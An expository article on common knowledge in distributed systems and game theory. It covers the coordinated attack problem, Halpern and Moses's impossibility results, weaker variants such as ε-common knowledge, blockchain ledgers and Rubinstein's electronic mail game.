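Suppose their protocol is to attack once they have reached level 100. They reach it when the 100th message arrives, but the general who sent that message can't tell whether it did. If she attacks anyway, she will attack alone whenever the message is lost. If she first waits for an acknowledgement, the other general can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so level 100 was not enough.

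The muddy children don't have this difficulty, because a finite level of knowledge is enough for each child to work out whether her own forehead is muddy. Each general's decision, however, depends on knowing what the other will decide.

### When messages can get lost

Halpern and Moses extend the result to any fact and any number of agents. They say that communication in a system is not guaranteed if two conditions hold:

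- At any moment, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on.
- If an agent receives no messages during some period, then for all it can tell, no other agent received any during that period either.

Their theorem compares a run with a silent run, in which the agents start in the same states and their clocks show the same readings, but no message arrives. At any time, a fact is common knowledge in the original run if and only if it is common knowledge in the silent one. So messages don't change what is common knowledge, however many arrive.

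The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived. If no messages have arrived, every agent has the same view as in the silent run, so the same facts are common knowledge in both runs.

Now take a run in which n messages have arrived, and assume that the theorem holds for any smaller number. Suppose Bob received the last message, and let Alice be any other member of the group. Alice has received nothing since then, so by the second condition there is another run in which she has the same view but Bob's message did not arrive. When some member of the group cannot tell two points apart, the same facts are common knowledge at both, so these two runs have the same common knowledge. Fewer than n messages have arrived in the second run, so by assumption it has the same common knowledge as the silent run, and therefore so does the first.

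In the silent run neither general attacks, so the generals don't have common knowledge that they are attacking. By the theorem, they don't have it in any other run either. Under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks. A protocol can make it very likely, but not certain, that if one general attacks, the other will too.

Some facts can still become common knowledge under the theorem. If all the agents can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not the agents send messages. Similarly, two generals with perfectly synchronised clocks could attack at noon if they had agreed to do so before they separated.

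But the theorem also implies that they could not then call the attack off. If they would attack at noon in the silent run, they would have common knowledge of the attack in that run, and therefore in every run that starts the same way. As long as neither may attack alone, they must attack at noon whatever messages they exchange before then.

### When messages always arrive but may take any length of time

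Guaranteed delivery doesn't let agents create common knowledge if there is no limit on how long it takes. Halpern and Moses replace the first condition with a weaker one, that any period, however long, could pass without a message arriving, and keep the second. Since the proof used only the second condition, the theorem still holds, and messages again make no difference to what is common knowledge.

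At any moment, an agent whose message is very late is in the same position as one whose message got lost. It may be sure that the message will arrive eventually, but it can't tell whether it already has.

The result covers a large class of systems, because computer scientists often define an asynchronous system as one with no limit on delivery times. It also applies when a sender tries to overcome message loss by repeating a message until she gets an acknowledgement. If each attempt has some chance of success, the message will eventually get through, but no fixed deadline is certain to be long enough, so delivery times have no limit.

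### When messages are at most 10 milliseconds late

A guaranteed delivery deadline may not be enough to create common knowledge, as Halpern and Moses show with an example about two processors, R2 and D2 (R and D for short). It is common knowledge that every message from R to D arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. R sends D a message that doesn't include the time it was sent. How long does it take before R and D have common knowledge that R sent it?

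Let ε be 10 milliseconds, and suppose R sends the message at time 0.

1. D knows that R sent the message as soon as it arrives, at either 0 or 10 milliseconds.
2. R can't tell which of these happened, so it has to wait until 10 milliseconds before it knows that D knows.
3. D can't tell whether the message was delayed. If it arrived immediately, R will need another 10 milliseconds to be sure of its arrival. So D has to wait until 10 milliseconds after receiving the message before it knows that R knows that D knows.
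4. For all R can tell, D received the message at 10 milliseconds and will be waiting until 20. Only at 20 milliseconds does R know that D knows that R knows that D knows.

By the same reasoning, each further level of "R knows that D knows" takes another 10 milliseconds. R and D have 100 levels after a second and 8,640,000 after a day. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never attain it.

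The reachability test gives the same answer. The table shows a chain of possible situations at 25 milliseconds, starting from the actual one, in which the message arrived immediately. It assumes that R could also have sent the message at 10 milliseconds, at 20, and so on.

| R sends the message at | D receives it at | Who cannot tell this from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | R |
| 0 ms | 10 ms | D |
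| 10 ms | 10 ms | R |
| 10 ms | 20 ms | D |
| 20 ms | 20 ms | R |
| 20 ms | 30 ms | D |
| 30 ms | 30 ms | – |

In the last row, R has not yet sent the message at 25 milliseconds. The chain takes six steps to get there, so "R knows that D knows" does not yet hold three times over. Ten milliseconds later, the chain needs two more steps to reach a situation in which R has not sent the message, but a long enough chain always reaches one.

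With a smaller ε, the agents reach each level of mutual knowledge sooner, but they still never attain common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues point out that this is true even if the message is certain to arrive within a nanosecond.

### Why everyone must get common knowledge at the same instant

The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If it were common knowledge that every message takes exactly 10 milliseconds, R and D would have common knowledge of this message 10 milliseconds after it was sent. If the commonly known delay were exactly an hour, they would have common knowledge of it after an hour.

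R can also remove the uncertainty by including the sending time in the message, if both processors can read the same clock. Suppose R marks the message as sent at time 0. Once the clock shows 10 milliseconds, the deadline has passed, so both know that D must have the message and that both of them can work this out. The message is then common knowledge, even though R still doesn't know whether it arrived immediately or after 10 milliseconds.

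The shared clock would not have been enough without the timestamp. In Moses's version of the example, R and D share a clock from the beginning, but they still fail to attain common knowledge because D knows the time but not when R sent the message. All the situations in the table are at 25 milliseconds, so a clock wouldn't rule out any of them.

In both of the cases that work, R and D can change their state of knowledge at the same moment. Halpern and Moses prove that this is necessary. By the fixed-point axiom, the members of a group must all come to know at the same moment that a fact is common knowledge. What each member knows depends only on her view, so every member's view must change at that moment. Informing people one after another can build any finite level of mutual knowledge, but it cannot build common knowledge, because the others' views do not change when the last person hears.

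### When nobody can be sure of the exact time

If common knowledge requires a simultaneous change, agents that can't guarantee simultaneity can't attain it. Moses gives a short proof for any system with two runs that look exactly the same to R at every moment, while everything D experiences happens slightly later in the second run, say by a millisecond.

Suppose some fact becomes common knowledge at noon in the first run, so R and D both learn at noon that it is common knowledge. In the second run, R has the same views at the same times, so it also learns this at noon. D has each of its views a millisecond later, so it learns this a millisecond after noon. But R and D must learn it at the same instant, so no protocol that they follow in both runs can guarantee that a fact will become common knowledge.

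Halpern and Moses prove a stronger result for systems with temporal imprecision. In such a system, for any run, any time and any two agents, there is a small limit such that one agent's history up to that time could have been delayed by any amount below the limit without changing the other agent's history.

Such variants let us move backwards through a run in steps that some agent cannot detect. Suppose the actual run has reached ten seconds, and D's history could have happened a microsecond later.

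1. R cannot tell the actual situation from the variant in which D is a microsecond behind.
2. In the variant, D has the view that it had in the actual run a microsecond earlier. So D cannot tell the variant from the actual run at that earlier time.

These two steps lead from ten seconds to one microsecond earlier, and repeating them ten million times leads back to the start of the run. A fact that is common knowledge at ten seconds is common knowledge at every point in the chain, including the start. The argument also works in the other direction, so agents in a system with temporal imprecision can neither gain nor lose common knowledge during a run.

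Halpern and Moses show that a system has temporal imprecision if it is somewhat uncertain when each processor starts and how long each message takes, even if every message has a strict deadline. Suppose R sends D a message and D replies immediately. In one run, each message takes 5 milliseconds. In another, D and its clock start a millisecond later, the message to D takes 6 milliseconds, and the reply takes 4. In both runs, D's clock shows 5 when the message arrives and R's shows 10 when the reply arrives. Neither processor can tell the two runs apart, and exchanging more messages doesn't help if their delays could have differed in the same way.

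By the same argument, the processors cannot use messages to synchronise their clocks perfectly. Every practical system seems to have at least a little of both kinds of uncertainty, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical distributed systems cannot attain common knowledge of anything new.

The results about lost and unlimited messages would hold even if the agents had perfect clocks, but the result about temporal imprecision depends on describing time finely enough for tiny differences to show up. Moses concedes this weakness and compares the result to the claim that the bits in a computer are not always 0 or 1. That claim is true, because bits pass through intermediate states, but programmers can usually ignore it. Whether a designer can ignore a microsecond's difference between two agents depends on what the agents have to do together.

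### The exceptions

The theorems leave a few ways for agents to have common knowledge, each of which requires something that ordinary messages don't provide.

| What the agents have | What can be common knowledge |
|---|---|
| A perfectly shared clock | The time, and any action they agreed in advance to take at that time, even if messages get lost |
| Guaranteed messages with a known, fixed delay | That someone sent a message, once the delay has passed |
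| Guaranteed messages with a known deadline, timestamps and a perfectly shared clock | That someone sent a message, once the deadline has passed |
| A single shared memory, whose contents determine what every agent knows | Whatever any of them knows |
| Facts built in before the run starts | Those facts, from the beginning |

The first four let all the agents' views change at the same instant. Built-in facts don't need such a change because they were common knowledge from the start.

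The first and third exceptions are harder to arrange than they look. Distant machines normally have to set their clocks by exchanging signals, and if the signals' delay is uncertain, the clocks won't agree perfectly. Timestamps also don't help if messages can get lost, because the sender can't be sure that a message has arrived by its deadline.

Agents get common knowledge most easily from facts built into the system, because whatever is true in every run is common knowledge from the start. Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall describe two ways that people come to have common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses compare built-in facts to one of them, which is belonging to the same community. Members of a community share certain facts because they belong to it, as licensed drivers all know what a red traffic light means. The other way is to be present together when something happens, which is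 much harder to imitate by sending messages.

### The muddy children's father

The father's announcement is the standard example of creating common knowledge by being present together. Each child takes a slightly different and uncertain time to hear and understand him, though the usual account treats them as hearing him at the same instant. Halpern and Moses point out that this uncertainty puts the children in the same position as R and D. Even if it is common knowledge that they will all hear and understand the father, they never get common knowledge of what he said. Strictly speaking, people can't attain common knowledge of any new fact.

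The children can still solve the puzzle, because they need only a finite level. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, every child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process what the father says, so no two children can be more than 2 milliseconds apart. If this range is common knowledge and the children can time very short intervals, each child knows 2 milliseconds after understanding him that all the others have understood him too. Each further level takes at most another 2 milliseconds.

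Three muddy children need E³m, which they have at most 14 milliseconds after the father speaks. With a hundred muddy children it would take up to 208 milliseconds, so the father only needs to pause briefly before his first question.

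## Which weaker conditions can real systems reach?

Banks move money between computers in different cities, and people make and keep agreements, even though common knowledge seems both necessary for coordination and unattainable in practice. Halpern and Moses give two explanations. Most coordination doesn't have to be exactly simultaneous, so weaker states of knowledge are enough for it. Designers can also often safely treat a fact as common knowledge even though, strictly speaking, it isn't.

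### Knowing within 10 milliseconds

R and D never attain common knowledge of R's message, because it might arrive immediately or after 10 milliseconds. But when R sends it, a weaker condition holds: within 10 milliseconds, both will know that R sent the message and that this condition holds.

Halpern and Moses turn this into a definition. Let Eᵋφ be true if some interval of length ε contains the present moment and every agent knows φ at some point in that interval. Then ε-common knowledge of φ is the greatest solution of

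X = Eᵋ(φ ∧ X)

ε-common knowledge is defined like common knowledge, but with Eᵋ in place of E. It lets agents coordinate their actions to within a time ε of each other. For example, suppose the two generals only have to attack within an hour of each other, and every messenger is certain to arrive within an hour. Then A can send the order and attack at once, and B can attack when the order arrives.

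R and D can guarantee that they act less than 10 milliseconds apart. If R waits 5 milliseconds before acting and D acts when the message arrives, they act 5 milliseconds apart whichever delay occurs. Halpern and Moses similarly note that R and D have ε/2-common knowledge of the message once ε/2 has passed. However long they wait, R and D cannot guarantee that they act simultaneously, because that would require common knowledge.

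Some channels deliver every message but have no deadline. Messages on these channels can create eventual common knowledge. To define it, let E◇φ be true if every agent knows φ at some time in the run, whether past, present or future. Eventual common knowledge of φ is the greatest solution of X = E◇(φ ∧ X). It supports tasks in which, if one agent acts, all the others act at some time. Halpern and Moses prove that messages without a deadline cannot create ε-common knowledge for any ε, so these channels cannot guarantee that agents act within a fixed time of one another.

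Agents can also coordinate by their own clocks. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) describes a contract that takes effect at noon if the attorneys have all the signatures by 11:30. Messages from the attorneys take at most five minutes. If everyone reads the same clock, it is common knowledge at noon that the contract is in force. If their clocks differ by a minute, everyone still knows it is in force when their own clock shows noon. The agents then have timestamped common knowledge of this fact. Timestamped common knowledge of φ is the greatest solution of X = Eᵀ(φ ∧ X), where Eᵀφ means that every agent knows φ when its own clock shows T.

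In a protocol that runs in rounds, T can be "the end of round 3" instead of a time of day, even if the processors reach that point at different moments.

| State of knowledge | When each agent knows | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant as the others | Simultaneous actions |
| ε-common knowledge | Within the same interval of length ε | Actions at most ε apart |
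| Eventual common knowledge | At some time in the run | If one agent acts, all do at some time |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When its own clock shows T | Each agent acting at T on its own clock |

Common knowledge implies ε-common knowledge, which implies ε′-common knowledge for any ε′ larger than ε, and all of these imply eventual common knowledge. The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. If the clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge is equivalent to common knowledge at time T. If they are always within ε of one another, it implies ε-common knowledge at T, and if every clock shows T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

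A fact can be ε-common knowledge without being true now, because the definition only guarantees that it is true at some point within ε. If a light changes from red to green, everyone may know first that it is red and then that it is green within the same interval. Weaker definitions like this one work best for facts that stay true, such as "R sent the message".

### The generals still cannot attack

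The weaker states don't help if messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol under which either general ever attacks can guarantee that the other will eventually attack too.

1. Under such a protocol, a general who attacks knows ψ. He also knows that the other will attack at some time, and will then know ψ too. By a version of the induction rule, ψ is eventual common knowledge.
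2. If a fact is never eventual common knowledge in the silent run, where no message arrives, it is never eventual common knowledge in any run with the same starting conditions and clock readings.
3. In the silent run neither general attacks, so ψ is never eventual common knowledge there.
4. Therefore neither general attacks in any run.

The second step also holds for ε-common knowledge, but only in that direction. Lost messages can create ε-common knowledge that delivered messages would have prevented. Suppose R and D have perfectly synchronised clocks and send each other "OK" every second, as long as all earlier messages have arrived on time. If one of R's messages is lost, D notices and stops sending, and a second later R notices D's silence. With ε equal to one second, it is then ε-common knowledge that a message was lost.

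Databases face the generals' problem when several sites have to commit a transaction, or make it final. In the standard method, two-phase commit, a coordinator checks whether every site can commit and sends the order only if all of them reply yes. A site that has replied yes must wait for the coordinator's decision, however long that takes, so that no site commits a transaction that another cancels. But the sites are certain to finish only if the decision eventually reaches them all, and no protocol can remove that condition.

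### Why the infinite list no longer works

The fixed point is equivalent to the infinite list for ordinary common knowledge, but not for eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show this with a run in which every messenger arrives and the generals keep acknowledging each other's messages forever. In this example, φ is the statement "General A is in favour of attacking".

After k messages have arrived, the generals have level-k mutual knowledge of φ. Every finite level of mutual knowledge therefore holds at some time, and so does every formula in the sequence E◇φ, E◇E◇φ, and so on. But the result about silent runs implies that φ is never eventual common knowledge.

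Eventually reaching each level is not enough for the fixed point, which requires each agent to know φ and X together at some time, and so to have reached every level by then. Each general eventually reaches any given level, but there is no moment at which he has reached them all, just as a clock that runs forever will pass every number but will never have passed all of them.

Whether an infinite list of statements about what agents know can define ε-common knowledge depends on how the model describes time. Fagin and colleagues measure time in whole ticks, so they can use such a list. Halpern and Moses treat time as continuous, so every statement in the list can be true even when the fixed-point definition isn't satisfied. Timestamped common knowledge doesn't have this problem, because each agent has to know all the statements at a single moment, when its clock shows T.

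### Acting as if it were common knowledge

Halpern and Moses's second answer concerns agents that behave as if they had common knowledge. Suppose R treats its message as common knowledge once it has sent it, and D does so once it has received it. R may be wrong for up to 10 milliseconds, until D receives the message. After that, both treat the message as common knowledge and nothing contradicts them.

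Database designers call the interval before that a window of vulnerability. Suppose a bank stores the same account balance at two sites, and a withdrawal commits at one site 50 milliseconds before it commits at the other. During those 50 milliseconds, a cash machine connected to the slower site could pay out the same money again, unless that site blocks access to the balance while it waits.

Halpern and Moses call a set of beliefs internally knowledge consistent if there is some subset of the runs, which one might call the ideal runs, that meets two conditions:

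- If only the ideal runs were possible, the beliefs would all be true.
- At every point of every run, each agent has the same history as it has at some point of an ideal run.

No agent can then discover that its run isn't ideal. For R and D, the ideal runs are those in which the message arrives immediately. R cannot tell whether it did, and if D gets the message late, D's history is the same as if R had just sent it.

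The second condition applies to each agent separately. While the message is on its way, R's history fits an ideal run in which D already has it, and D's history fits a different ideal run in which R hasn't sent it yet. Under internal knowledge consistency, each agent's beliefs fit its own evidence, so the agents will never detect the error, but it can still lead them to act inconsistently with each other.

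Fagin and colleagues offer a test for whether assuming common knowledge is harmless. A designer can analyse a system with a coarse model of time, in which agents attain common knowledge, and then check that the system still meets its specification in a finer model.

The muddy children pass this test because they still answer correctly if they hear their father a few milliseconds apart, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving her own. If the specification also required them to answer at exactly the same time, the coarse model would not be good enough.

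### Tying knowledge to events

Halpern and Moses kept the definition of common knowledge and defined weaker states alongside it. Gonczarowski and Moses instead proposed changing the definition. They point out that a few seconds into a video call, there seems to be no good reason not to treat the opening words as common knowledge. Under the usual definition, those words never become common knowledge because the network's delay varies.

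Their definition ties each agent's knowledge to a local event, which is one that the agent always recognises when it happens, such as sending or receiving a message. Let E@φ be true in a run if every agent's event happens at some time in that run, and each agent knows φ whenever its own event happens. Common knowledge of φ between the agents at those events is the greatest solution of

X = E@(φ ∧ X)

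It is a property of a whole run, so it doesn't begin at any particular moment. In this case the infinite list gives the same result. If the agents' knowledge doesn't change over time, the new definition also matches the old one.

In the main example, two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are right, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, A learns that conditions are right and sends an emissary to tell B. The emissary is certain to arrive, but the trip may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, and they can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

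Under the old definition, the generals don't have common knowledge of the conditions until sundown, which is too late to prepare. Under the new one, they have common knowledge between A when she sends the emissary and B when the emissary arrives. When A sends the emissary, she knows that B will know the conditions when the emissary arrives, that B will then know that she knew this when she sent him, and so on. So A can start preparing immediately, and B can start when the emissary arrives.

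The definition doesn't require the two events to be close together in time. Gonczarowski and Moses also apply it to a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver, and to a letter in *Back to the Future Part II* that arrives 70 years after its sender posted it.

The definition does require co-occurrence, meaning that in every run either all the events happen or none of them do. Co-occurrence is sufficient for common knowledge by the same argument as for the handshake, except that an agent whose event is happening knows only that the others' events happen at some time in the run, not that they are happening now. It therefore becomes common knowledge that all the events happen in the run. Co-occurrence is also necessary if common knowledge is always to accompany the events.

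Fagin and colleagues had already described the same condition, calling it eventual coordination. The new notion is closer to eventual common knowledge than its name suggests, because the two definitions imply that a fact is eventual common knowledge in a run exactly when it is common knowledge in the new sense for some choice of events.

The improvement is that the events are now explicit. A gains little from knowing that B will eventually hear the news, since B might hear it after sundown. If she knows that B will hear it when the emissary arrives, more than an hour before sundown, she can act on that knowledge.

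### What the new definition recovers

Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose two agents have a common prior, each has a posterior for some statement at the time of its own event, and these posteriors are common knowledge in the new sense. If each event happens at most once in a run, the posteriors are equal. The proof is much like Aumann's, but it averages over the runs in which the agents have this common knowledge.

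The statement must have the same truth value throughout a run. Otherwise, an agent who writes "it is raining today" on a wet Monday could be certain of it, while the agent who reads the message on a dry Tuesday is certain it is false. Both opinions could be common knowledge without any real disagreement.

They also show that agents can reach common knowledge in the new sense. Suppose two agents exchange messages with unknown delays, and their clocks start at unknown times. If every message includes the sender's clock reading and the reading on the last message the sender received, and there are finitely many initial possibilities, then after a finite time the content of all future messages is common knowledge in the new sense. Agents who repeatedly announce their posteriors therefore still end up agreeing, although in most cases they never gain any new common knowledge in the old sense.

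Another result describes how players should behave in a family of attack games in which A and B each decide whether and when to attack. The attack succeeds only if conditions are right, A starts by time 49, and B starts by time 99. Each player gets 1 if the attack succeeds, 0 if there is no attack, and an infinite loss if an attack fails.

How the players should attack depends heavily on how they communicate. In one game, A's messages take 50 or 51 periods, so A has to attack before B has heard anything. In another, her messages may take from 1 to 100 periods, so she has to wait for B to reply that a message arrived in time.

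In every such game, the best strategy is for the players to pass on everything they know and for each to attack as soon as she has her part of common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are right and that both players' events happen before their deadlines. This strategy is a Nash equilibrium, never leads to a failed attack, and does at least as well in every situation as any other strategy that avoids failed attacks. The result assumes that failure is infinitely bad. If failure is only finitely bad, the result needs a probabilistic version of the definition.

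### Messages that may never arrive

If the emissary might be captured, A's sending him and B's receiving him no longer co-occur, so the generals don't have common knowledge in the new sense either. Gonczarowski and Moses don't consider this a shortcoming. The usual consequences of common knowledge also fail when messages may never arrive, so they think a notion that still applied should not be called common knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means their definition deals with uncertainty about when a message will arrive, not whether it will. The definition also doesn't help with tasks that must happen at exactly the same instant, which still require common knowledge in the old sense.

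Friedenberg and Halpern independently proposed a related notion in 2023, which they call action-stamped common belief. Each agent, if and when it acts, believes a given statement, believes that the other agent believes it if and when that agent acts, and so on. Since the condition concerns an agent's beliefs only if it acts, it can apply even when one agent may never act. It can therefore describe agents who follow a shared plan over an unreliable channel, but it doesn't guarantee that they will all carry out the plan.

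*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) argues, more radically, that the impossibility results come from a poor choice of model, one that treats each message as a separate, one-way act. If the basic unit were instead a two-way transaction that either completes for both parties or leaves both unchanged, a completed transaction would amount to common knowledge.

That would be true if both parties could tell at the same instant that the transaction had completed, as with a handshake. But on a network that can lose signals, the parties have to build the transaction from those signals, and whoever sends the last one cannot tell whether it arrived. This is the generals' problem again. The argument shows what a two-way transaction would provide, but not how to build one on a lossy network.

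### Reaching consensus

Consensus protocols get several processors to settle on the same value even if some fail. If the protocol guarantees that the working processors all decide within time ε of one another, the value is, roughly, ε-common knowledge as soon as one of them decides. If it guarantees only that each will decide eventually, the value is eventual common knowledge.

Looser timing does not always make things simpler. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) notes Halpern, Moses and Waarts's discovery that optimal protocols for eventual agreement involve a more complex notion, continual common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues describe this as generally stronger than ordinary common knowledge.

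Consensus also relies on facts that designers build in. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) considers two agents who must agree on 0 or 1. It is common knowledge that one starts with 0 and the other with 1. If one of them chooses the value, her choice can become common knowledge only if her strategy is common knowledge.

Assuming common knowledge can hide some of the synchronisation a task needs. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) measures tasks by how many layers of synchronisation they need. If establishing a fact would take j layers, assuming it is common knowledge reduces the total by j. For example, one standard model of parallel computing saves a layer by assuming that everyone knows which processes are taking part. A real system whose machines can join and leave still needs that layer.

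### What a blockchain provides

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions whose participants have to reach agreement without knowing who else is taking part. Each participant has their own copy, and the most recent entries may still change. Halpern and Pass asked what the honest participants, those who have followed the protocol since joining, know about one another's copies.

The first property is T-consistency, which means that if you remove the last T transactions from an honest participant's ledger, the remaining entries will be at the start of every honest participant's ledger from then on. You can think of these remaining entries as confirmed.

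This is not enough for signing contracts. Suppose T is 6, Ann's ledger has 16 entries and a contract is the tenth. The contract is confirmed for Ann, so she knows Ben has it too. But if Ben's ledger has only 12 entries, the contract is among his last six, and he can't rule out that it will disappear. If his ledger never grows, he will never know that Ann has the contract.

The protocol therefore also needs a growth property: within some time Δ, every honest participant's ledger must be at least as long as Ann's is now. Halpern and Pass prove that with both properties, once a contract is confirmed for one honest participant, the honest participants have a version of ε-common knowledge with Δ as the interval. Within Δ, they will all know from then on that the contract is confirmed. They will also all know that within a further Δ they will all know this from then on, and so on. "From then on"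 matters because people who join later must also find the contract confirmed.

This is enough for some agreements. Suppose two people want to sign a contract if an event appears on the ledger. Signing alone is disastrous, and both must sign within 2Δ of the event being confirmed on a judge's copy. If each signs when the event is confirmed on their own copy, they sign within Δ of each other and meet the deadline.

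Other agreements need further guarantees. If people sign by adding entries to the ledger, the protocol must ensure that new entries appear in time. If the deadline is a number of blocks, the ledger must also not grow so fast that other transactions crowd out the signatures.

Gonczarowski and Moses suggest that their definition could help economists analyse blockchains, where the rules of a contract reach participants at different times. Applied strictly, the definition requires a guarantee that Halpern and Pass could not find in any known protocol. Bitcoin's protocol has both properties only with high probability, provided that most participants are honest and the difficulty of adding blocks is set appropriately for the network's delays.

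Halpern and Pass adapt their theorem by having participants assume that both properties hold in their run. This assumption is very likely to be true at the outset, but a participant may later receive evidence that it is false.

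## How close to common knowledge is close enough?

The generals' protocol must never let one of them attack alone, whereas most people who arrange to meet will accept a small risk of waiting alone. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even for them, a high level of mutual knowledge may not be good enough. Under standard assumptions about rationality, two people who have exchanged a hundred messages can behave as if they had exchanged none, although a single message would have been enough.

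### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies two players who have to coordinate when only one of them knows which game they are playing. The version below is a story about a dinner, with payoffs from *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017).

A restaurant is open tonight with probability 1/2. Ann knows whether it is open, but Ben doesn't. Each decides separately whether to go. Each gets 0 for staying home, 1 for meeting the other at the open restaurant, and −2 for going when it is closed or when the other stays home.

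If the restaurant is open, Ann's phone automatically sends Ben's phone a message. Each phone then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Ann and Ben then each see how many messages their own phone has sent.

Even if the restaurant is open, it is worth going only if the other person will go with a probability above 2/3. The following argument shows that neither ever does:

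1. If Ann's phone has sent nothing, the restaurant is closed, so she stays home.
2. If Ben's phone has sent nothing, either the restaurant is closed (probability 0.5) or it is open and Ann's message got lost (probability 0.005). He is 99% sure that it is closed, so he stays home.
3. If Ann's phone has sent one message, either that message got lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and Ben's answer got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). She therefore gives a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.5025, to Ben having heard nothing, in which case he stays home. Even if he is certain to go otherwise, going is worth at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 to her, which is about −0.51. She stays home.
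4. If Ben's phone has sent one message, either that message got lost, in which case Ann stays home by step 3, or Ann's second message got lost. The probabilities are the same as in step 3, so he stays home too.
5. The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages.

On evenings when the restaurant is open, the phones send 100 messages on average. At least 17 arrive on 84% of those evenings, which gives Ann and Ben level-17 mutual knowledge that the restaurant is open. They still stay home, though they could both go if this were common knowledge.

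More reliable phones would not help. If the loss rate is ε, the probability in step 3 is 1/(2 − ε), which is above 1/2 however small ε is. When the exchange ends, each person learns only that it stopped in one of two places, which are almost equally likely.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If the loss from going alone were less than 0.99, step 3 would fail, because Ann might do better by going. Lederman points out in a doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, that ordinary meetings are often like this. Waiting fifteen minutes for a friend is a small loss compared with the value of the meeting, and the friend who doesn't turn up faces consequences later. But some other details of the story can change, and *Faulty Communication*, by Stephen Morris, extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of more than two.

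### Why one message is better than a hundred

Now suppose the phones don't send automatic answers. Ann sends Ben one message saying that the restaurant is open and that she is going, and then she goes. Ben goes if the message arrives.

Ann expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from going, so she prefers it to staying home. If Ben gets the message, he is sure of getting 1 if he goes. If he doesn't get it, he is in the same position as in step 2 and stays home. Neither can gain by acting differently, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

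Two generals with the same payoffs could do the same thing. General A sends the plan and attacks, and General B attacks if the plan arrives. This doesn't contradict the proof that they cannot attack, because the proof assumes that neither ever attacks alone, and here A does so 1% of the time.

In another equilibrium, they both stay home whatever happens, so Ben needs a reason to think Ann will go. Her message gives him one, because she wants him to come only if she is going herself and so has no reason to lie. She can also reduce the risk by sending the message twice. Both copies get lost only once in 10,000 times, which raises the value of going to 0.9997.

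The automatic answers do harm because they change what Ann can infer from silence. Without them, she expects to hear nothing from Ben, so she learns nothing from his silence and remains 99% sure that he got the message. With them, silence means that either her message or his answer was lost, and she is only 49.75% sure that he got it. It then makes sense for her to wait for an answer before she goes, but if she does, Ben has to worry about whether his answer arrived.

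The table shows the evening's average value when the restaurant is open, as each of them in turn becomes more cautious.

| When they go | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always goes, and Ben goes if her message arrives | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Ann now waits for his answer | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Ben now waits for her answer to that | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| Ann now waits for one more answer | 0.961 | 0.941 |

Whoever becomes more cautious gains about 0.01, because they no longer risk going alone, and the other loses about 0.03. A few rounds of this do little damage. But at every stage one of them can gain by waiting for one more answer, so the only stable outcome is that neither ever goes.

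Rubinstein noted in the original paper that a limit on the number of messages solves the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben are both certain that Ben's phone will answer once and that Ann's phone won't reply to the answer. Ben can then go as soon as he gets her message, because he is 99% sure that his answer will reach her, and Ann can go if she gets it. This works even if the limit isn't common knowledge, as long as each is certain that no further message is coming.

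Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied a more realistic version in 2001, in which players choose whether to send messages, and attending to messages slightly lowers their payoffs. In some equilibria of this version, the players go after a few messages. Lederman reports that these equilibria are evolutionarily stable when the losses from attending are small, whereas ignoring every message is not.

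### Common p-belief

Counting levels of knowledge doesn't explain why one message works and a hundred don't. A measure that does explain it is common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet studied in 1989. A person p-believes a fact if she gives it a probability of at least p. A fact φ is common p-belief if some event X has happened and, whenever X happens:

- everyone p-believes that X has happened, and
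- everyone p-believes φ.

X plays the same role here as a self-evident event does in common knowledge. One could instead define common p-belief by a list: each person p-believes φ, p-believes that the other p-believes φ, and so on. Lederman's survey notes that the two kinds of definition can differ when p is below 1. Probabilities don't combine the way knowledge does, since someone can give 0.9 to each of two facts but only 0.8 to both being true.

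Suppose Ann sends Ben a single message, and let X be the event that Ben has received it. Whenever X occurs, Ben is certain of it and Ann assigns it probability 0.99. Both are also certain that the restaurant is open, so they have common 0.99-belief that it is open. The doubt does not grow with each further level of belief about the other's beliefs, because the same event X supports every level.

With automatic answers, no event X works nearly as well. We can order the possible situations by the total number of messages the phones have sent. X cannot include the situation with no messages, because Ann then knows that the restaurant is closed, so the lowest situation in X has at least one message. In that situation, either Ann or Ben gives a probability of at least 0.5025 to the situation just below, which is outside X, and therefore gives X at most 0.4975. However many messages arrive, "the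 restaurant is open" is not common p-belief for any p above 0.4975. Ann and Ben each need to be more than 2/3 sure that the other will go, so even a hundred messages with automatic answers are not close enough to common knowledge, although one message without them is.

Monderer and Samet proved that if players have common p-belief about which game they are playing, and p is high enough, they have an approximate equilibrium close to the one they would have under common knowledge. In an approximate equilibrium, no player expects to gain more than a small amount by acting differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds. In an *ex ante* approximate equilibrium, this condition holds before players receive any private information. In an *ex post* one, it still holds after they have received it.

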